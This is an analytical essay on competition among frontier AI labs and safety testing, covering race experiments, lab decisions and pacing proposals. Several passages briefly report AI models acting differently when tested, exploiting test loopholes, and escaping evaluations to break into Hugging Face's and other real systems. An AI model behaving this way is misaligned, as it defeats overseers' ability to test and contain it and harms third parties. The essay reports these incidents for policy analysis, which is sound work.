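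This matters for plans to let outside evaluators compare the labs' unreleased models. The leading American labs would probably learn that they are close to one another. If their executives believe that a small lead could become permanent, the news might make them hurry. If they have accepted that leads fade, the same news should do less harm, and a lab that learned it was well ahead could test for longer. Fudenberg and Koh's warning was about modest improvements in monitoring whether rivals had stopped, but it also suggests that more openness doesn't automatically make a race safer.

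Most of these results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but AI labs in second and third place release their models too. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine a race in which the loser's precautions count, and find that both sides then take fewer. Part of each side's safety work protects a rival's win, which it values less than its own. Suppose the two sides affect the danger equally, neither knows its own capability, and enmity is 0.9. Each then chooses only 55 percent as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered. With enmity at 0.45, each chooses 78 percent as much. A smaller gap between winning and losing therefore gives labs another reason to be careful, because they lose less when their caution helps a competitor.

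Competitors can also be wrong about who is ahead. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built its own. By 1961 it had learned that the estimate was wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the Americans then had about 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. The build-up continued anyway, and by 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000. However, the United States had other reasons to want missiles, and a race between superpowers is an imperfect guide to a race between companies.

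## What experiments and company records show about safety under competition

Economic models must assume how competitors respond to prizes and dangers. Experiments can test some of those assumptions because researchers can change one feature of a contest at a time, but the paid volunteers who compete risk only a little money. The labs' own records cover the actual decisions, but several things usually changed at once, and outsiders see only what companies publish or employees leak.

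### A race between pairs of volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose between a safe step, which moved their company forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved it by 1.5. The unsafe step also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. The player who had gone further won 100 points, which were shared if the players tied.

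Only a winner, or a player who tied for first, faced the danger. That player could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race, with probability

$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{unsafe rounds}}{\text{all rounds}}$$

The researchers set the maximum risk, *p*<sub>max</sub>, at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different pairs. Before collecting the data, they had registered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. People didn't play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60. Their general appetite for risk, which the researchers had measured with a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict their play either. (The researchers added the 10 percent group later.)

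The level of danger may have mattered so little because the rules of the game made a small amount of unsafe play very attractive in both groups. In a nine-round race, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 points each. If one plays a single unsafe round and the other doesn't respond, the first wins the whole prize and has 110.4 points. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 percent chance of losing those points, so the player can expect about 99. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, the player can expect about 103.

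Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among those who had played safe and were level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move. People also seemed more likely to play unsafe when they were behind. When both players had just played safe, a player's odds of playing unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead.

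The result about falling behind is the weaker of the two, barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect is reversed, with leaders slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The researchers chose these analyses after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the results are only associations, because each choice depended on what had already happened in the race.

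Every race had the same prize of 100 points, and every participant knew its size, so the experiment didn't test whether people who overrate a prize take more risks, or whether they take fewer once they learn its true value. Everyone also played against a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much from the higher immediate pay. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they held the competition constant, but still recommend policies to reduce competitive pressure.

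Researchers could easily run a version with different prizes. If the prize were 10 points, that single unsafe step would gain a player about 4 points instead of about 40 at a maximum risk of 90 percent. Researchers could also leave players unsure of the prize and reveal its size halfway through the race, which would be much closer to correcting an executive's belief.

### Contests in which the winner takes more or less

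Some older experiments did vary how much the winner takes. In *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016), 237 volunteers in Copenhagen competed in groups of three for a total of 360 Danish kroner, then worth about $61. Each could pay to raise their expected score, which the researchers called effort, or to make their score less predictable. The instructions compared the contest to firing an old cannon. Moving the cannon forward makes every shot land further away, while lengthening its barrel makes both very long and very short shots more likely.

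Paying for a less predictable score is a gamble that makes sense only if coming last costs little and coming first is worth much more than coming second. The groups competed under four ways of dividing the money and could choose any level of effort and gambling from 0 to 30.

| Prizes for first, second and third (kroner) | Gambling that theory predicts | Average gambling | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
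| 360, 0, 0 | 10 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 0 | 4.8 | 17.3 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 17.1 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 0 | 3.9 | 13.8 |

People gambled most when the winner took everything. Sharing the money reduced gambling by 13 to 31 percent, far less than theory predicts. This is better evidence of a prize's effect than the race game, because the researchers changed the prize themselves. It suggests that a smaller reward for coming first reduces risk-taking, but that people respond sluggishly. Many kept paying for gambles that lose money on average, though they did so less as they gained experience.

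The experiment differs from an AI race in two ways. When the top two shared the money equally, players mainly had to avoid coming last, and they became more careful because a gamble made last place more likely. A lab that shortens its tests releases its product sooner and accepts a small chance of disaster, so fear of coming last may make it less careful. The volunteers' gambles also put nobody outside the contest in danger.

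Winner-take-all prizes made Andersson and colleagues' volunteers work noticeably harder only in comparison with the most even division of the money. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020), however, found in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* that people worked hardest when the best performer took everything. People worked less hard when the prize was divided in proportion to performance, or when a lottery chose one winner and a better performance only improved the odds. The lottery result fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' argument that competitors have less reason to cut precautions when luck matters more, but it measures effort and isn't direct evidence about caution.

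People may also take risks in a contest when the prize gives them no reason to. In *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), 192 Norwegian students each received 100 points a round and could bet some of them on a lottery that paid out one time in five. Whoever finished the round with the most points won cash. The best strategy was to bet nothing. If all three of a player's rivals bet, all three lose 51 percent of the time, and a player who kept all 100 points then wins.

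Most students bet anyway. The average bet was 18 points in groups of two, 37 in groups of four, and above 50 in groups of four that were told the winner's score after each round. In the most competitive version, fewer than one in ten students chose the best strategy at first, and only about three in ten did by the last round. The winner took all the cash in every version, so the differences came from the number of rivals and from being told the winner's score.

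If executives react similarly, they would still rush somewhat even with a perfectly accurate view of the market. AI labs constantly see their rivals' benchmark scores, which resemble the announcements of the winner's score. But executives have far more time and advice than students in a computer room, and their mistakes have much more serious consequences for them.

### Language models in the same race

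In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues including Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) repeated the two-player race with seven language models. People had played unsafe in 56 percent of the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. Each model also tended to play much the same way every time, while people varied a great deal.

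These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies' models by safety, because a model can choose a step without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested whether an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff 17 percent of the time. In another test, the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, and the model's choices then depended partly on which letter meant safe.

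The prize was again 100 points throughout, so the repeat doesn't show how players respond to a smaller prize. In any case, a model's choices are poor evidence of what the people who run labs would do.

### Shorter tests and weaker tests at OpenAI

The best-known account of a lab cutting its safety tests appeared in the Financial Times on April 11, 2025. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter said OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups only days to evaluate new models, and had reduced the resources for the work. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had days for the reasoning model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester calling the change "reckless".

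Comparing six months with a few days probably overstates how much testing time was cut. OpenAI described the six months before GPT-4's release as time spent making the model safer, so that period included fixing problems as well as testing for them. OpenAI also replied that it had automated much of its testing. When a set of questions that once took people weeks can run overnight, a shorter test may find just as much.

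Two other complaints concerned the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune some models, which means training them further on specialized material, to find out how dangerous a determined user could make them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI had also tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model that its developers are still changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

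OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the finished models and that no common standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's reply about automation is a reasonable defence of shorter tests, but it doesn't explain why the company hadn't fine-tuned its newer models. Repeating the same questions for an extra month would not have helped.

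Tests can also become less reliable when nobody is in a hurry. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass even a six-month evaluation, so the time a lab spends on testing is a poor measure of how much it learns about the model.

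The people who spoke to the Financial Times said OpenAI was hurrying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, which is a motive to stay level with rivals rather than to win for good. More frequent releases could also have reduced the testing time for each model. A team that can do 24 weeks of testing a year can give one model all 24 weeks, or six models four weeks each. Competition may well be why a lab releases six models, even if nobody there expects a permanent lead.

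This account is also hard to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that no law required the labs to tell the public what their models could do. Eight sources make it unlikely that the complaints came from one disgruntled employee, but they can't show how much testing time fell on average or whether the shorter tests missed anything.

### A late report from Google and a code red at OpenAI

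Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a lab usually describes a model's safety tests. Google explained that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model internally. It published a model card about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that the card contained little information.

If that is true, Google delayed the report but not the testing. A late report still does harm, because outsiders can't look for gaps in the tests until the public is already using the model. Google led Epoch's index for 16 days that spring, almost entirely within those three weeks, so its model was no longer in the lead by the time outsiders could read about the tests. The timing is equally consistent with Google wanting to enjoy a short lead and with its staff being slow to finish the paperwork, and Google's explanation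 doesn't settle which it was.

OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is much clearer evidence about motives, because Altman was plainly afraid of losing users. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT because Google was catching up, and reportedly postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks and retook first place on Epoch's index.

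But the projects Altman postponed were commercial, and the published accounts of his memo don't describe a cut in safety testing. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.2 nearly ready, since such a model takes more than two weeks to build. The code red shows that a rival's success can make a lab hurry, but it is weak evidence that the lab tested less and no evidence that Altman expected the next release to win the race.

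### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it requires. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In a new clause that attracted more criticism, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

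The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". A lab that kept to all of these conditions could relax its rules only a little. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met most of them, at a time when it had a commercial reason to be lenient.

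The clause resembles the strategy that many of Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers seem to have followed, which was to play safe until the rival stopped doing so. It doesn't depend on the size of any prize, so persuading OpenAI's leaders that being first is worth little wouldn't change it, but evidence that rivals were keeping their safeguards would remove the reason to use it. The clause allowed OpenAI to weaken its safeguards later but didn't itself cut any test. The promised public statement should show whether the company does weaken them.

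Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever other labs were doing. The commitment had been part of its safety policy since 2023. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

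Anthropic openly gave competition as its reason for weakening a safety rule, so this is the clearest evidence of cause among these cases. But it cited its rivals' behaviour and its belief that a careful lab should stay near the front, and it might have given the same explanation if it had expected no extra profit from being first. The explanation may also be incomplete, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had financial reasons to avoid a promise that could stop its work.

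Time reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A lab that is ahead risks less by waiting, as Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. But when leads last only days or weeks, a lab may seldom be sure enough that it is ahead for the promise to apply.

Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic still chose to postpone its next pretraining run by about six weeks, although rivals were close behind. But it had given up a rule that outsiders could have held it to when it didn't want to wait.

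### Labs that held models back

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. The company said the model was a leap forward in hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic executive, described that release as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

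Anthropic kept the new model from most customers for two months, and OpenAI held the top score on Epoch's index throughout. A lab that placed a high value on every week in first place would hardly have held back such a model for that long. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's sales much, because its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, though it might have grown even faster with the new model on sale.

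Anthropic may have been able to wait because it was well ahead in the ability that worried it. Epoch later estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. If rivals were nearly that far behind, Anthropic would still have been ahead after two months of caution. The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially, because it gave important customers something their competitors couldn't buy and spared Anthropic the blame for a wave of attacks made with its model. The case therefore shows that a leading lab can hold back a product, but not that it would do so if it stood to lose a lot.

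OpenAI's decision to slow down in August is a harder test, because Anthropic then had the highest score on Epoch's index. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of hacking risks. Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos Preview in April because of the same risks, but OpenAI also paused part of its development work.

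Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. If the pause delayed Astra by the full two weeks, it accounts for about a sixth of the time Anthropic led that summer. OpenAI was behind and chose to stay behind for longer, which is the opposite of what one would expect if falling behind makes competitors reckless.

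A rule set in advance may have helped OpenAI decide to pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing if a model reached the critical level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. OpenAI had written most of the framework in 2023, before anyone knew which model would reach that level or how close its rivals would be. A company that makes such a promise early doesn't have to weigh each week of delay against its competitors' plans. By August 18, however, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework because its models were reaching once-hypothetical thresholds, and it described the changes as a tightening of its standards.

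OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to stop. Two of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI learned of the attack only a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The company denied that its new safeguards were a direct reaction to the breach, but it would have been under pressure to act anyway. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have paused for Astra's test results alone.

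The breach suggests that more testing isn't always safer. The models caused harm during a test because OpenAI hadn't isolated them well enough. Anthropic then found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations. In early August, OpenAI's staff said they were slowing down testing while they improved security, so testing less was the cautious choice for a few weeks.

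By September 1, OpenAI was confident enough to plan a limited release of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model critical for cybersecurity, a rating the company had never given before. Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The announcement came 25 days after OpenAI's first warning. That is longer than the few days it reportedly gave o3, but Astra was far more dangerous, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI's testing had become more adequate.

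### Fear of falling behind and hope of winning for good

Competition influenced several of these decisions, but companies and their employees nearly always cited rivals' current behaviour as the reason. OpenAI's testers talked about keeping pace, Altman worried about ChatGPT's users, and Kaplan objected to stopping alone. Even while OpenAI was pausing, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company felt great urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

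The hope of a final victory may still motivate this. An executive who expects one lab to win everything will also care about this month's users, and would be unwise to tell reporters about plans for permanent dominance. An internal document that justified a shorter test with a forecast of lasting advantage would be strong evidence of that hope, but the accounts of these cases don't quote one.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that executives' beliefs about the stakes are probably sincere, but that they also fear going out of business. A start-up that loses money depends on investors who expect rapid growth. If it falls behind, it may have to close or sell itself to owners who want to move even faster. That danger can seem far more real to its managers than a rare catastrophe. The article's author works for a company that insures AI risks and recommends making such insurance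 compulsory, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

If fear of collapse were the main cause, the richest labs should be the most careful, but the evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic postponed its pretraining run in the same month that it raised $81 billion, when it had little reason to fear for its survival. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a safety report, although it was never in danger of running out of money. Two decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and publishing a report late is much less serious than skipping a test.

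The same article cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, about as many wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". The article concludes that labs particularly neglect catastrophic risks. That may be right, but a lab without rivals could neglect them too, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm.

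## Whether correcting beliefs would slow the labs

A lab that hurries because it fears falling behind may not test longer after learning that leads are short. Telling labs and their investors the truth about the market is still the easiest remedy, since it needs no new law. The alternatives are to reduce what a lab gains by being first or to hold every lab to a common rule on how fast it develops AI.

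### Who would have to change their minds

The heads of the labs already know that today's leads are short. Amodei estimates that the American frontier labs are a few months apart. If these executives are wrong, they are probably wrong about the next few years. Sales figures can't disprove a forecast that automated research will make a later lead permanent, though comparisons of the labs' unreleased models might.

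Outsiders can't measure how much of a lab's immediate profit depends on being ahead, but the lab could learn a good deal from its own records of what customers do in the weeks after a rival matches its best model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 after about eight days. A short lead is worth little in sales if Anthropic's large customers then bought as much as before, and a lot if many of them moved work to OpenAI. An attempt to correct executives' beliefs could therefore show that they had underrated being first.

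The effect of evidence also depends on who sees it and whether they see it together. At Anthropic, seven co-founders control a bare majority of the votes on most matters, so a few people could act on better information. But as the worked example of corrected beliefs showed, a lab that changes its mind privately may gain nothing by waiting while its rivals still rush. Public evidence does more because each lab knows that the others have seen it too. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so it has to publish quarterly results, which competitors can compare with the dates when it gained and lost the top score. Those results are too coarse to show the effect of an eight-day lead, but they might show that of a three-month lead.

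### Why a better-informed lab might still hurry

Suppose a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by five percentage points, and an executive learns that the commercial prize is $10 billion, not $100 billion. The contest now adds $500 million to the expected cost of waiting a month, down from $5 billion. But a lab that needs investors' money has to care what they believe, even if its executives know those beliefs are wrong.

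But the lab also plans to raise $80 billion by selling new shares at a $2 trillion valuation. Its investors still think being first is decisive, so the delay makes them value the company 3 percent lower. To raise the same amount, the lab has to sell about 4.12 percent of itself instead of 4 percent. That difference costs existing shareholders about $2.5 billion, five times what the executive now thinks the contest adds to the cost of waiting. So although the executive's estimate of the prize has fallen by 90 percent, the cost of waiting has fallen by only 60 percent, from $7.5 billion to $3 billion.

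Even investors who know that being first is overrated may pay more for shares in the leading lab. Someone who plans to sell in a year cares mostly about what the next buyer will pay, so persuading investors one at a time may not be enough to slow the labs.

If investors all lost faith at once, the labs would have less money for chips and AI would probably advance more slowly, but nobody would have become more careful. A lab that couldn't raise its next round might even cut spending on tests whose value customers can't see. Executives with plenty of cash are in the best position to act on a corrected belief. Anthropic had $131 billion in October, before its stock offering, and could have waited months without raising more.

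### Two races that continued after the fear had gone

The United States began building an atomic bomb largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, recalled in his memoir *Alsos* (1947) that the papers proved Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in any reasonable time. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed and tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

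By then the project had other purposes. The war with Japan was still going on, and officials had spent close to $2 billion that they would have to justify to Congress. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, described his colleagues' reasons for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Secrecy also kept most of the people working on the bomb from learning that the Germans had given up.

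The United States kept building missiles for years after it learned that the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union did not exist. Desmond Ball's history *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) attributes the final number of missiles largely to bargaining between the Kennedy administration, Congress and the Air Force, which wanted many more. Kennedy had also campaigned on closing the gap, so it would have been awkward for him to announce that it did not exist.

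In both cases a government had overestimated its rival. The parallel with AI labs is loose, because the labs do have close rivals and may instead be overestimating the value of beating them. But the other motives apply to the labs too. Their researchers are curious and have careers to think about. A lab that has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power has to keep its revenue growing, even if it decides that being first matters less than it thought.

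Companies should find it easier than governments to stop a project that loses money, because shareholders and lenders eventually refuse to pay for it, but this can take time. In 1998 Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, published evidence that internet traffic was roughly doubling every year, while many in the telecommunications industry believed it was doubling every hundred days. Despite this public correction, companies went on laying far too much cable for about two more years, and cut back when share prices collapsed and they could no longer borrow.

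### Making the prize smaller

A law that reduces the reward for being first works even on an executive who overrates that reward. If he thinks the reward is ten times its true size, halving it should still halve his estimate.

The law has to narrow the gap between first and second place as a share of what the leader would lose in a disaster, which a flat tax on profits doesn't do. Suppose the leading lab earns $10 billion a year and the runner-up $4 billion. A 25 percent tax leaves them with $7.5 billion and $3 billion. The gap is a quarter smaller, but so is the profit a disaster would destroy, so the labs have the same reason to gamble as before. A 50 percent tax on profits above $4 billion leaves them with $7 billion and $4 billion. That cuts the gap from 60 percent of the leader's profit to 43 percent, which makes gambling less attractive. The Windfall Clause would do something similar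 by contract, if labs could trust each other to honour it.

Large customers could also make second place more valuable by dividing their work among several labs. Governments could help by making it easier to change supplier. A lab could then no longer turn a short lead into customers who stay for years, but it could also lose customers much faster while it was behind, so it might worry more about each week of delay.

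*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough estimate of the effect a smaller prize might have. In its main scenario, the prize makes up half of what the industry stands to gain. If it made up a quarter, labs would cut capability research from 50 percent of their computing power to about 8 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 percent. If the labs' other gains stayed the same, the prize would have to shrink by two-thirds to reach that share, which is a very large change.

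The calculation also applies if the labs merely believe the prize is that small, as long as all three believe it. If only one did, that lab would cut its research to about 5 percent, by a rough estimate from the paper's formulas, and the risk would still be about 65 percent.

### One rule for every lab

The same model allows a comparison with a rule that limits the share of computing power each lab may use to make AI more capable.

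| Remedy | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One lab almost stops | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| Prize cut from half to a quarter of the industry's gains | 8% | 49% |
| Common rule that may delay AI by up to 12 months | 8% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

One lab that gives up almost all its capability research achieves only 27 percent of what the same restriction would achieve across all labs. Cutting the prize does about as much as a rule for all labs that may delay AI by at most a year. Only the rule with no limit on delay reduces the danger to a few percent, and it makes development take nearly four times as long. Because the scenario is invented, the ranking of the remedies is more informative than the percentages.

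A common rule needn't reduce the labs' present income. They can use the computing power they don't spend on research to serve customers. Anthropic had to rent expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, so it could presumably have sold more if it had had more computing power.

The rule also doesn't require anyone to hold accurate beliefs about the prize, but somebody has to enforce it. At the slow pace the model recommends, another month of delay reduces the danger by far less than a self-interested lab would require to keep waiting. Each lab would therefore gain by secretly speeding up, so a voluntary pledge would collapse. Most of that gain comes from the contest for the prize, so labs that expected less from winning would have less reason to cheat or to lobby against the rule. Correcting their beliefs could make a common rule easier to keep, even if it didn't slow anyone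 by itself.

American competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow their products may look like a cartel that restricts output. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites Justice Department guidance under which courts weigh the benefits and harms of some joint standard-setting instead of banning it outright. The paper suggests keeping standards for safety and pace separate from any agreement on prices or output. A government that imposed the rule itself would avoid much of this problem.

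### What the labs offered in late 2026

Amodei published his three-step plan for pacing on September 12. The first step was to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and it was the only one Anthropic committed to without waiting for others. The second step, common safety standards and limits on speed for companies in democratic countries, needed the rest of the industry and some help from governments. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

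He said he changed his mind about speed because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Both are reasons to think AI is more dangerous. He didn't argue that being first had become less valuable, and he wrote that labs could coordinate their pace "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) noted a few days later in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but their agreement did not commit them to anything.

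On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding.

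A law that copied the accord would still let each lab go as fast as it liked. In the model, labs respond to more effective safety research by speeding up, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk. The accord could help indirectly if its auditors learned how to check what a later speed limit would depend on. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may learn nothing about one another.

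Four weeks later, Anthropic had to explain its position to investors in a stock market filing. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company would admit evaluators but would not slow down on its own, because it thought the other measures were useless unless the whole industry took part. A filing is better evidence of a company's intentions than an essay, since investors can sue over it. Anthropic then went a little further than this reading suggests and postponed its next pretraining run by about six weeks.

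OpenAI made its own proposal in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, described a plan by Jakub Pachocki to base common limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, and *n* is the number of fragments. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores.

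On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea. They wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a penalty. They also wrote that OpenAI had paused work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", when an AI agent got out of a closed training environment. They gave no figure for this cost.

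A capability limit could shrink the prize for being first as well as slow the labs, depending on when labs may go past the limit, which OpenAI left open. If every lab has to wait until all may proceed, a lab that reaches the limit three months early loses its whole lead. If each lab may proceed as soon as it has shown its own safeguards, the lead goes to whichever lab finishes its safety work first. Labs would then have a strong reason to do safety work quickly, but also to do only as much as whoever checks it requires.

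Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures and published Anthropic's record of loss over time, which labs rarely disclose. He also explained that perplexity alone would make a poor limit because it measures only what a model learns in pretraining. A lab that had reached the limit could keep making its models more capable through the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches them to solve science problems and write code.

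Publishing that record gave rivals some information about Anthropic's position, but a month earlier the company had kept most of the key evidence about its research out of METR's published assessment. Anthropic seems willing to reveal its progress to rivals but not its methods. That suggests it still values its lead, although a company worried about the speed of the whole industry would also keep such methods secret.

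### What these offers say about the prize

Nearly everything the labs offered depended on their rivals joining in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how the company divides its computing power, how well it oversees its AI agents and how much of its research AI performs. Anthropic said it would expect the numbers to change "if there were coordination on pacing the frontier". Publishing the figures on computing power is useful because a regulator would need them to enforce a limit on capability research. But Anthropic also implied that it would divide its computing power differently if its rivals did the same.

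Such offers fit the view that labs race because their rivals do, but they don't show what a lab thinks it could win. An executive who expects the first lab to take everything would refuse to slow down alone. So would one who expects only a modest gain from being first but fears losing customers and investors.

None of the leaders has said that being first is worth less than he used to think. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman praised commercial competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They thought labs needed shared rules so that rivals wouldn't overtake the cautious ones.

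The labs' unconditional delays support the same conclusion. OpenAI's pauses in August and September followed test results and security failures, and Anthropic said it needed its six-week delay for security and alignment work. These decisions show that new evidence of danger can slow a lab without an agreement. No lab has yet said that it slowed down because it had less to gain from hurrying.

Some pressure for restraint also comes from within the labs. Constantin mentions an earlier call in July that involved 1,134 employees of frontier labs. Staff are a useful audience for evidence about how much being first is worth, because a lab can't easily replace its best researchers. But many staff own shares and would lose money if investors became less hopeful.

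### Whether pacing serves the leader's business

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. He wrote that Anthropic was outcompeting OpenAI and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the government to require, so a new law would cost its competitors more. Anthropic could also drop its promises whenever they got in its way.

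Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested another commercial motive for pacing, since spending billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. If investors have begun to doubt that the race pays, labs could please them by slowing down together and saving the money. Pacing would then be a sign that beliefs about the value of winning were already changing. But investors were still eager in November, when they paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first asked.

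Some pacing rules help a leader more than others. The leader stays ahead if every lab must advance at the same speed, but followers catch up if every lab must stop at the same level until all may proceed. The rule's effect also depends on how fast each lab would otherwise move. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Google had reported no significant speed-up, so a speed limit might slow Anthropic more than Google.

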